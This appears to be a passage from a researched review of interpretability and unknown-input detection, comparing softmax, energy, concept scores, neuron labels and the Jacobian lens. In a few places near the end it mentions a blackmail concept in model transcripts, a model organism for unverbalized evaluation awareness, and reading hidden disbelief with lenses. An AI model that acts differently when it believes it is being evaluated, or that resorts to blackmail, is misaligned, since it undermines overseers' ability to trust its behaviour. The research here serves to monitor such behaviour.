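In several studies, energy detected unknown inputs modestly better than softmax. Bhatti and colleagues trained linear classifiers on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used the other four as unknowns. Using energy instead of softmax raised the AUROC with each of three pretrained networks, from 0.60 to 0.65, from 0.66 to 0.71 and from 0.84 to 0.87.

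The choice of network mattered much more than the choice of score. Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than chance with the two weaker networks (0.48 and 0.49) but reached 0.88 with CLIP, the strongest. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), in its review of earlier work, likewise reports that classifiers with better accuracy on known classes tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. This needn't contradict the aircraft result, because AUROC counts all unknowns, and a stronger network can separate most of them from known inputs better while remaining confidently wrong about the rest.

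Energy doesn't reliably outperform softmax, however. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested 13 models trained to sort scanned pages into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. On contemporary documents, energy had the higher AUROC for nine models and softmax for four, and switching to energy changed AUROC by between −0.08 and +0.05. At a threshold that accepted 95% of pages of the known types, the best model still accepted 59.5% of the pages that belonged to none of them.

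They also found that some of the apparent success at rejection did not depend much on document type. The training pages came from the archives of tobacco companies. When the known test pages came from the same archives, five image models separated them well from newer documents of unknown types. When the known test pages were also newer documents, the AUROC fell by 0.23 to 0.28, to between 0.59 and 0.67. The models had apparently assigned high confidence to pages that looked like old scans.

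Results improve more when training gives the level of the scores some meaning. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to sort photographs of apple leaves into five classes, healthy and four diseases, and tested it on cars, textures and flowers. The figures are AUROCs:

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy, same network | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
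| Separate sigmoids | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Energy, after further training | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra "unknown" class | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The softmax classifier was generally more confident about flowers than about leaves. According to the figures, using the energy score on the same network brought almost no improvement and did slightly worse on flowers, although Shah describes it as a meaningful improvement. Nothing in softmax training pushed the classifier to keep its logits low on flowers.

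Separate sigmoids did much better without any examples of unknowns. Each was trained on one yes-or-no question, such as scab or not scab, so all five scores could be low at once. The "no" examples were only leaves from the other four classes, which may be why the result was good but not excellent. For the further training on energy, Shah supplied the missing examples of unknowns by adding 1,600 unrelated images, and penalized the network when a leaf had high energy or one of these images had low energy. In one pair of examples after this training, a diseased leaf had an energy of −9.4 and a flower had −1.4.

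The nearly perfect result for an extra "unknown" class, which Shah trained on the same 1,600 images, needs some caution. None of the three test sets contains an unlisted leaf disease, the kind of near unknown that would turn up in an orchard. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It recognized bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

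Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested sigmoids on networks that keep adapting to incoming images. The images were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, and half came from unknown classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and photographs of house numbers as unknowns, replacing the softmax with sigmoids raised the AUROC of a common method, Tent, from 0.70 to 0.83. Accuracy on known classes, before any rejection, barely changed, from 85.3% to 85.1%.

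At the thresholds that best balanced rejecting unknown images with correctly labelling known ones, Tent with sigmoids rejected 79.7% of unknown images instead of 49.2%, but it accepted and correctly labelled only 69.9% of known ones, down from 74.8%. When Li and Shelhamer applied the sigmoids directly to the logits of the softmax-trained network, accuracy on clean images fell from 93.9% to 89.3%, and they had to retrain the last layer to recover it.

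The gain nearly disappeared on a harder task. With corrupted ImageNet images and no adjustment, sigmoids raised the AUROC only from 0.435 to 0.460, still below chance, and lowered accuracy from 18.2% to 15.1%. The unknowns were corrupted versions of images from ImageNet-O, which is close to a worst case because its creators picked images that ImageNet classifiers get wrong with high confidence.

How different an input looks to people is a poor guide to how hard it is to reject. In Shah's experiment, most methods found cars about as hard to reject as flowers. In Li and Shelhamer's experiment, Tent with a softmax separated CIFAR-10 less well from house numbers (0.70) than from other animals and objects (0.77), even though the animals and objects look much more like CIFAR-10 images.

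### What a raw score still lacks

Li and colleagues argue that all logit-based methods measure the wrong thing, namely uncertainty about which known label applies. An ImageNet photograph showing several of the listed objects has an uncertain label but is still a known input. A classifier of cars and trucks can confidently label a dog that has the features that distinguish trucks from cars, even though the dog is an unknown input. When set to accept 95% of known images, logit-based detectors including maximum softmax, maximum logit and energy also accepted more than 60% of unknown ones, on average across 14 networks trained on ImageNet. The detectors did worse with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accepting over 90% of unknown inputs from two other sets of sentence pairs.

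A logit is evidence about the features that separate the listed classes. The raw logit, before the softmax, preserves how strongly an input has those features, but an input that is nothing like the class's training examples can also score high, like the dog with a "car" logit of 9. Accepting the label "car" also requires evidence that cars occur in that part of the feature space, which can come from stored examples of cars or from training on things that aren't cars.

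The activation often contains that evidence even when the classifier's output doesn't. In Shah's original softmax-trained network, distance to the nearest training leaves separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81. The softmax AUROC reported alongside it is 0.58, which doesn't match the 0.415 in the main results, but both are much lower than 0.81.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSAJEV*, found a similar gap in a multimodal language model that classifies satellite images by choosing among lettered options. They read the choice from a single activation by comparing the letters' logits. The choice is forced because no letter stands for "none of the above". On a set with 14 listed and 7 unlisted kinds of scene, the softmax over the letters had an AUROC of 0.385, meaning the model tended to be more confident about unlisted scenes than listed ones. Mahalanobis distance from the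 same activation to the average of 16 reference images per class scored 0.915. Part of the reversal came from training the model on a different list, which left it only 27.4% accurate even on the listed scenes. After retraining on the 14 listed kinds, the softmax scored 0.764 and the distance 0.943. On a second set the gap was much smaller, with 0.963 for the softmax and 0.994 for the distance.

Distance-based detectors can also fail. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that distance and residual detectors get worse, as energy detectors do, when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two produced overlapping activations, and Mahalanobis distance separated known from unknown images with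 an AUROC of only 0.537.

To estimate how much of the error comes from the detector, researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from both known and unknown images, which a real detector couldn't do. The classifier's remaining error estimates how far the activations themselves fail to separate the two groups. Even with a very large version of DINOv2, its AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score on unknown classes similar to those in ImageNet. The best ordinary detector scored well below that, largely because it had no information about which of the many directions in the activation would matter for unknowns it wasn't trained on.

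## Does a high concept score show that the concept is present?

Unlike an ordinary classifier, whose labels are fixed in training, a concept scorer can take a new list of concepts at any time, because it needs only one vector per concept. In language models, that vector usually comes from labelled examples. For images, it often comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. The concept score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

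CLIP's training raises each image's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the same batch, as Oikarinen and Weng explain in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022). To classify a new image, the user writes some labels and picks the one most similar to the image.

### Three low similarities

Suppose the labels are "dog", "piano" and "lighthouse", and the image is a photograph of an empty car park. To turn the similarities into shares, CLIP multiplies them by a scale of about 100 and applies a softmax:

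| Label | Similarity | Logit | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.21 | 21 | 0.94 |
| Piano | 0.18 | 18 | 0.05 |
| Lighthouse | 0.17 | 17 | 0.02 |

A lead of 0.03 in similarity is enough to give "dog" 94%.

Reporting the raw similarity helps only if the user knows what counts as low, which depends on the model. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for each of 37 image-text models. They compared 2,000 background images, such as handwritten digits and photographs of pets, with 553 concept phrases, kept each image's highest similarity, and set the threshold at the value that only about 5% of these maximums exceeded. It was about 0.30 for OpenAI's CLIP models, about 0.10 for the first SigLIP models and 0.58 for the weakest model. A similarity of 0.21 is therefore well below the threshold in CLIP but about twice the threshold in SigLIP. These thresholds are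 stricter than a user with three labels needs, because each background image had 553 chances to match a phrase.

### Parts that aren't in the picture

A concept bottleneck model scores an input on a list of concepts and then predicts its class from those scores alone. The scores also serve as the explanation, so they need to be right. The original design requires images that people have labelled for every concept. Newer versions use CLIP similarities instead, which takes much less work. Two of the versions described in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) score 4,589 named concepts from a CLIP output of only 512 numbers. Scores computed this way can't all vary independently, and *CHOQOLATE* (2026) notes that related concepts tend to score high together.

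Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether the similarities depend on what is visible in an image. They picked a concept, such as a dome, that is typical of one class and missing from another. They compared images of the first class with and without the concept, and images of the second class. The scores below appear to be cosines multiplied by 100.

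| Dataset | Typical class, concept visible | Typical class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is how often the group of images without the concept got the higher score, and chance would give 0.50. The similarities did separate the two classes, so a high score for "dome" would mostly indicate a style of building that tends to have domes, whether or not one is in view.

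None of these scores went through a softmax, so removing the normalization would not have helped. A threshold could easily make things worse, because the average scores for visible parts are all below 0.20 and the CLIP threshold of 0.30 would reject most of those images.

Scores trained on yes-or-no labels can do much better if the labels have enough influence on training. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) gave each of 112 bird attributes its own sigmoid. They trained five models separately and paired the concept detector from one with the final classifier from another. If a detector had used "white belly" to encode something else, the swap should have made the predictions much less accurate, but accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. On a synthetic task, they then reduced the weight of the concept labels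 in training. The models still classified almost perfectly, but agreement between their concept scores and the true concepts fell to chance. A user could not have detected this from the sigmoid outputs and the accuracy alone.

*Aperture* (2026), a bottleneck for satellite images, replaces CLIP with a multimodal language model. It prompts the model to say whether a concept, such as a thin flare stack, is present and computes the score from the logits for "yes" and "no". This score is absolute evidence, though the model can still be wrong or overconfident.

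### How much present and absent concepts overlap

A concept vector can score each token, which is a fragment of text or a patch of an image. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of tokens inside a labelled concept with those of tokens from inputs that didn't contain the concept. On a dataset of photographed surfaces, they found the threshold that only 2% of the tokens from inputs without the concept exceeded. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept exceeded that threshold.

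One example is a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror. The heatmaps for "animal" and "person" highlight the same region, although the picture contains no person. Many patches of the car score no higher for "car" than the background does.

The highest scores were more reliable. Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens with these scores SuperActivators, and their detector reports a concept if at least one token scores above a high threshold. The table compares this detector with three alternatives on four of their six main datasets, using the vision version of Llama 3.2. The figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases detected. A perfect score is 1.

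| Dataset | Average over tokens | Summary token | Asking the model | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (photographs) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in text) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The highest token beat the best alternative by 0.06 to 0.14 across all six, but an F1 of 0.45 for emotions is still poor.

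Detection usually worked best when only the top 5–10% of a concept's tokens passed the threshold. This is partly because a rule that needs only one high token can easily produce false detections. If 2% of absent-concept tokens pass and an image has 500 patches, about ten will pass in an average image without the concept. The rule therefore needs a much stricter cut-off, especially for longer inputs, but it can still detect the concept when most of the concept's tokens fall below that cut-off. On their site, DebugML, the researchers report that in most inputs fewer than one in five of a concept's tokens are SuperActivators.

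They also offer a theory of how the gap arises. Attention is the step in which a language model mixes information between tokens. Suppose one attention component reads a concept direction and writes back along it. Token i's score then changes by

new s_i = s_i + λ × (weighted average of all the scores s_j), with weights proportional to e^(γ · s_i · s_j)

where λ and γ are positive constants. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, take twenty tokens with scores of 2, 1 and eighteen zeros. After one step the scores are 2.62, 1.32 and 0.15. The gap between the top two has grown by 31% and the gap below them by 17%, so the highest token pulls away. After many such steps the top tokens would become relatively similar to each other, but real networks have too few layers to get that far. The theory needs some tokens to be ahead at the start, and Goldberg and colleagues leave open why they are.

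Setting the thresholds also requires labelled examples with and without each concept, and many users of concept vectors skip this calibration.

### Heatmaps that always have a bright spot

Researchers often rescale each heatmap to its own range before displaying it:

rescaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The highest value in the map always becomes 1. A map with raw values between 0.001 and 0.003 gets the same range of colours as one with values between 2 and 6, so every image has a bright spot for every concept unless the map is completely flat.

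*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed bounds instead. It computes a typical high heatmap value for images that show the concept and another for images that don't. For every new image, it maps the first value to 1 and the second to 0, and sets anything above the first to 1 and anything below the second to 0.

One experiment compared the two methods on a small network trained to recognize cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Each training image carried a letter in a coloured square: C for cucumbers, T for taxis and Z for zebras. For each letter, the experiment produced heatmaps for 200 images with the letter and 200 without it.

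| Measure | Letter | Fixed bounds | Each image's own range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness, letter absent | C | 0.003 | 0.441 |
| | T | 0.001 | 0.267 |
| Overlap with the letter, letter present | C | 0.425 | 0.400 |
| | T | 0.446 | 0.414 |

On images without the letter, rescaling each image separately made the maps more than 150 times as bright as using fixed bounds, but the two methods located the letter about equally well when it was present. An evaluation that used only images containing the concept would therefore have missed the problem almost entirely. Coloured squares are easy to detect, so fixed bounds may not work as well for subtler concepts.

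The network hadn't learned to detect the letter Z and classified any picture without a C or a T as a zebra. With fixed bounds, the map for Z therefore didn't pick out the letter even when it was plainly in the picture. That is correct as an explanation of the network, but someone using the map to find Zs would conclude that there were none.

Rescaling across concepts causes a similar loss. *CBX-Bench* (2026) has multimodal models rate concept explanations. It shows them the five highest concept scores for each image, scaled to add up to 100%. Scores of 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 become 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and so do scores a hundred times as large. The raters also see the image, so they can notice that a concept is absent, but the percentages don't help them do so.

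In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) likewise rescale concept attributions, which measure how much each concept contributed to a prediction, so that their absolute values sum to one. The resulting percentages describe each concept's share of the prediction and shouldn't be read as the strength of the concept in the image. They also warn that a concept can be highly active without affecting the prediction.

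### Can a neuron have no label?

Neuron labelling starts from a single unit of the network and looks for a word that describes it. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP to score a large set of images against every word on a list, by default 20,000 common English words. It then records how strongly the neuron responds to each image and picks the word whose scores best match those responses. The basic method picks a word even when the best match is poor, so it can't report that no label fits.

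Oikarinen and Weng labelled the neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class, using different lists of candidate words. They measured how close each label was in meaning to the true class name, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average was 0.97 when the list contained the class names, 0.53 with a list of 20,000 common words, and 0.42 with an older list of visual concepts. The neurons were the same each time, and every neuron got a label whichever list was used. For neurons in the middle of a network, nobody knows whether the list contains the right words. When Oikarinen and Weng had people check 500 random neurons, the labels were a good match for 65.5% of them.

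Network Dissection, an earlier method (2017), can leave a neuron unlabelled. It compares the image regions where a neuron is most active with regions that people have marked as showing a concept, and labels the neuron only if the overlap exceeds 4% of their combined area. This test is lenient because two regions of equal size pass if about 8% of each overlaps the other. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) adds a threshold to CLIP-Dissect so that it can also leave neurons unlabelled, since some neurons may not have a clear label.

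Many researchers now show a language model the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask it for a label. The prompt determines whether the model can decline. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tells the model to answer "Unlabelable" if the sentences have no common thread, and not to force a label. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) allows "No clear concept" only if the model can't find any stable broad theme, but a model can nearly always find one among 25 products from a shop.

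The top inputs alone are weak evidence for a label, because they show when a neuron is active but not when it is inactive. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) measures activation on images with and without the labelled concept. A neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active on 95% of images of snowy mountains, but also on 53% of other images. If 1% of images show a snowy mountain, activity in this neuron raises the probability that an image shows one to only 1.8%. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses inactive cases earlier in the process, by showing the labelling model images that resemble the top ones but barely activate the neuron.

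A more general check is whether a label predicts activity on new images. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) give a multimodal model the label and a balanced set of images, and ask which images the label fits. A useless label gets an F1 of about 50%. With the best settings, average scores were 67% for synthetic faces, 70% for tissue slides and 71% for satellite images. When the true names of facial features were known, those names scored 88%, so the realistic ceiling is below 100%. Users of any method that produces labels could run this test and withdraw the labels that score near 50%.

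Meissen and colleagues also found that the most extreme images can mislead. A feature for pale tissue staining was sometimes most active on empty slides. On tissue slides and satellite images, labels based on the most extreme examples scored about six points below the best labels. This is compatible with the SuperActivator results, because Goldberg and colleagues knew which concept they were looking for and set the threshold with labelled examples, whereas a labelling model has to infer the concept from the extreme images.

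### Units that respond to an absence

The network that recognized zebras by a missing C and T is a simple case of an encoded absence, a term from *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026). A unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the unit's activation. The unit needs only a negative weight from something that detects the concept and a positive input from elsewhere.

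Suppose a unit computes the evidence for an Irish setter minus the evidence for a Sussex spaniel. A photograph of a setter alone might give 3 − 0 = 3. Adding an equally visible spaniel would give 3 − 3 = 0, although the evidence for the setter is unchanged. The unit's raw activation is therefore relative evidence, even before any softmax.

To see how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch chosen because it activated the unit least lowered it to 0.94. In ResNet-50 the corresponding figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03, and a vision transformer showed a smaller drop. In the examples they inspected, units that responded to one breed of dog were often suppressed by features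 of similar breeds. Labelling methods that look only at the top images can't find those features, because the top images lack them.

Missing an encoded absence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on skin lesions after adding a coloured patch to every benign image. A standard correction stopped the classifier from treating the patch as evidence for "benign". But it still classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch correctly, because it continued to treat the lack of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Correcting for both the presence and the absence of the patch raised that figure to 43%.

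### Concepts the scorer doesn't know

A concept that is present can also score low because the scoring model never learned it. Luo and colleagues built OODConceptBench to measure this. It covers 560 concept phrases in seven groups, including fictional things, fine textures and concepts specific to particular cultures. A model counts as recognizing a concept if the similarity between the image and the phrase exceeds that model's threshold.

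The 37 models recognized between 1.3% and 79.8% of the 30,752 images. On a harder subset of 14,285 images, the range was 0.5% to 59.6%. Averaged over the models, recognition on the harder subset was 69% for fictional things and 25% for fine textures. Newer models did better overall, with those from 2025 averaging 52% and those from 2021 averaging 23%, though progress was uneven.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The thresholds are strict, and lower ones would count more images as recognized. Luo and colleagues also chose the harder subset by taking images with low similarity to their assigned phrase, which would tend to select any images that a web search had matched with the wrong phrase. Even so, no model passed 80% on the full set. If the scorer can't recognize the correct concept, adding its label to the candidate list may not help, because a wrong label for a concept it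 recognizes better can still get the highest share.

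## What does a ranked list of a model's internal words or features show?

A language model's vocabulary is a ready-made candidate set. It contains every token the model can output, often 100,000 or more, and the model's last step gives each token a logit. If researchers apply that step to an activation from an earlier layer, they get a ranked list of tokens without choosing any concepts or labelling any examples.

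The simplest version, the logit lens, treats an activation from an earlier layer as if it were the final one. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers store information in directions that the model's last step doesn't decode correctly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), summarizing previous research, reports that the logit lens is also biased towards some tokens and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

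In July 2026 Anthropic published a refinement called the Jacobian lens. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces it to general readers, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) is the technical paper.

### From an activation to a list of words

The Jacobian lens has four steps, which the formula applies from right to left:

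lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Here h is the activation at one layer and position. Each layer has its own J, a square table of numbers. Each entry is the average rate at which a small change in one number in h changes one number in the model's final activation. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these rates over 1,000 texts, and over the current position and all later ones, so J covers words the model might output later as well as the next word. Multiplying h by J converts h into the form the last step takes as input.

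The norm step divides the result by its root mean square, a measure of the typical size of its entries, and then multiplies each entry by a fixed weight. W_U is the model's output table, with one row per token. Multiplying by it gives each token a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into shares. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens lists "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

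### What the norm and the softmax remove

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) rewrites the logit of a word w as a dot product divided by a scale:

logit of w = (d_w · h) / r

The direction d_w belongs to the word, while r, the root mean square of J · h, is the same for every word. If h becomes a hundred times shorter, the dot product and r both shrink a hundredfold and the logit stays the same. The norm therefore removes the activation's length, and the softmax then removes whatever level the logits have in common. With a vocabulary of only three words, three very different activations can give the same readout:

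| Activation | Dot products (spider, web, leg) | r | Logits | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong match | 6, 4, 2 | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Same direction, a hundredth of the length | 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.02 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Points away from all three words | −14, −16, −18 | 2 | −7, −8, −9 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

A ranked list also omits the gaps between the shares, so "spider" would come first even if it led by a hair.

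The order can be misleading too, because a dot product grows with the length of the word's vector. A word vector of length 1.2 with a cosine of 0.5 ranks above one of length 1 with a cosine of 0.55, although the second is closer in direction. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, suggests that English words may have slightly longer vectors, which would help them reach the top of the list even when the model is working in another language.

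### A top word at every layer

A ranked list always has a top word, even when the list means nothing. For example, Gurnee and colleagues call the readouts from roughly the first third of the model "noisy and largely uninterpretable".

Excess kurtosis shows whether any words stand out from the rest of the vocabulary, though not whether they are the right ones. It is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are far from the rest. For the lens logits, it was near zero through the first third of the layers and then rose. Normalizing the logits by adding a constant to all of them, or by multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change it.

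The top word can score far above the average even when the logits have zero excess kurtosis. If the logits for 100,000 words were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest would typically be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. Searching many lists also makes chance matches more likely. Reading a text of 100 tokens at 25 layers produces 2,500 lists. If each list were in random order, a given word would appear in the top ten 0.25 times on average across all the lists, and a set of 30 suspicious words would appear there 7.5 times in total.

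Some directions have no matching word at any depth. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, each with its own direction. A feature for numerical limits had a kurtosis of 20.9, and its top words included "limits", "Limit" and "limit". A feature for the loop variable in a countdown loop had a kurtosis of 0.3, and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation had 0.5. The top words for both were unrelated to what the features appeared to represent. Excluding features that simply promote the next word, only about 15% passed the kurtosis threshold at the best layer. Every feature has a top word, so using it as the feature's label would produce many meaningless labels.

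A list can also look sensible even when it depends little on the activation. The tuned lens, a related method, uses a translation trained for each layer to predict the model's final output. In the early layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from a learned constant, which is the same for every input.

An activation may have content even if its ranked list is uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. They did find evidence, without using the lens, that something changes about a third of the way through the model. They gave the model a blend of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation roughly followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the model's depth, it was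 usually close to what one country or the other would have produced.

### Three ways to read the lens

Gurnee and colleagues read the same word directions in three ways:

| Reading | Question | Result when no word fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Which words score highest? | A full list |
| One word's score against a threshold | Is this word's direction strong enough here? | "No", if the threshold suits the word and layer |
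| Sparse decomposition | Which k words together best rebuild the activation? | Up to k words and a poor reconstruction |

The second reading is the dot product or cosine between the activation and one word's direction, computed without ranking the rest of the vocabulary. It can provide absolute evidence if someone has measured the scores that occur when the concept is absent.

Sparse decomposition looks for a small set of words whose directions, each multiplied by a positive number, approximately add up to the activation. It tends to avoid the near-duplicates that fill a ranked list, such as "big" and "bigger", because once one is in the set, the other adds little. But choosing the number of words, k, in advance assumes that this many are active. With k set to 25, the method could return 25 words for an early layer where none is meaningful.

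In *J-Space* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues chose k by adding words until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a direction from an equally large random set would. The count was near zero in the first third of the model, so this version of the decomposition can return no words. It levelled off at a median of about 25 in the middle layers, which is where the usual k of 25 comes from. The count varies between texts, however, so a fixed k of 25 will be too high for some activations and too low for others.

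Even at the median count, the words explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained. In the car and truck example, a large residual showed that the dog was an unknown input. Here a large residual is normal, so it can't be used to detect that the vocabulary lacks the right word.

The 25 words in a readout can also overlap in meaning. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". "Whale" in the readout may therefore mean only that the text is about sea animals. With lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the top 25 at one or more of the middle or late layers, and only one or two at a single layer.

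### Controls that give the words some weight

The most useful control for a ranked list measures how often a word appears when it shouldn't. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on a subject such as citrus fruits, and counted a success if the target ranked first at any layer and position. This rule makes the control demanding, because each word has many chances to produce a false positive. Targets still appeared at a rate of about zero without the instruction to concentrate, compared with a substantial share of trials with it.

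The target also ranked first on most trials when the prompt mentioned it without an instruction to think about it. Telling the model not to think about it produced about the same rate. Ranking first is therefore evidence that the concept is active, but not that the model is deliberately working with it.

Other controls test whether the directions affect the model's behavior. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. Before it answered, the researchers swapped the activation's components along two word directions, such as those for "soccer" and "rugby". The swapped-in item entered the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

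They then built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each vector into a part that could be rebuilt from 16 lens words and a remainder. The first part held a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance. When they scaled both parts to the same size, swapping the first part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder succeeded in 5%.

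Some of this success is built in, because J measures effects on the model's output. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a harder test. In the question about legs, replacing the unspoken "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept made the new concept's answer rank first 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

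The swaps show that many word directions carry roughly the meaning of their words, but not that a word is present whenever it ranks highly. The raw match between activation and word did give evidence of presence. In another set of swaps, the average cosine between the activation and the original word's direction predicted well whether a swap would work. Countries had the highest cosines, and 42 of their 48 swaps succeeded. Number words had the lowest, and none of their 48 swaps succeeded at normal strength. The model was still using numbers, so it may represent them in directions that don't match the number words. In such cases, a low score is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

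A concept can also be present but unused. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates whether the model was continuing a Spanish passage or naming the passage's language. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, but when the model was continuing the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

### Concepts without a word

The vocabulary is large, but it contains tokens rather than concepts. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "photo" in a readout could be part of "photoperiodism" or of many other words. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' transcripts, the idea of blackmail appears only as "black".

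They tried to fix this with a separate "template lens" for about 12,700 common words, including ones that span several tokens. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally complete. The new lens listed "blackmail" directly, but it also ranked a few words highly in many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, so they removed those words. A high rank is more informative when the word usually ranks low, and a single list doesn't show how a word usually ranks.

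The top words may also be predictions rather than topics. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses the Jacobian lens as an average over the outputs the model predicts, and finds that these include both the next few tokens and more important concepts. In the last few layers, the lens mostly lists the next token.

### What outside researchers found

Nanda finds the evidence for an internal working memory compelling, but he expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives. He recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses and asks for more data on its reliability.

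With two colleagues, he repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swapping words before the model reported its choice had a weak positive effect, and telling the model what to think about worked moderately well. The tests on translation and spelling errors replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, which he says could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. On multi-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so that test couldn't show that the model was using the intermediate concept. He suspects the questions were too easy.

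Other comparisons favour the Jacobian lens over the logit lens, but only slightly or on little evidence. *J-Space* tried both on a single spider prompt with a known answer, using Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, whereas the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for suppressed words in Minerva-7B and found slightly more with the Jacobian lens at every depth, such as 14 against 12 in the earliest layers and 25 against 21 in the later ones. The extra words are an improvement only if they aren't false positives.

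To predict the behaviour of a specially trained model, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds up the lens shares of chosen words, including a set taken from Gurnee and colleagues, into a single score. This score is still relative, because it falls if words outside the set score higher, even when the set's own logits stay the same.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counted how often words related to falsity appeared in the lens readout while a model discussed a false statement, and compared this with a baseline rate when there was no such statement. The original model's rate was well above the baseline, which is reasonable evidence that it registered the falsehood. When another prompt got the model to go along with a false statement, the lens didn't reveal hidden disbelief. This is weaker evidence that there was none, since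 the lens could have missed it.

### Features that must switch on

Sparse autoencoders use a list of features learned from the model's activations instead of the model's vocabulary. The autoencoder scores each feature, sets most scores to zero, and rebuilds the activation from the rest. Researchers then label the features much as they label neurons.

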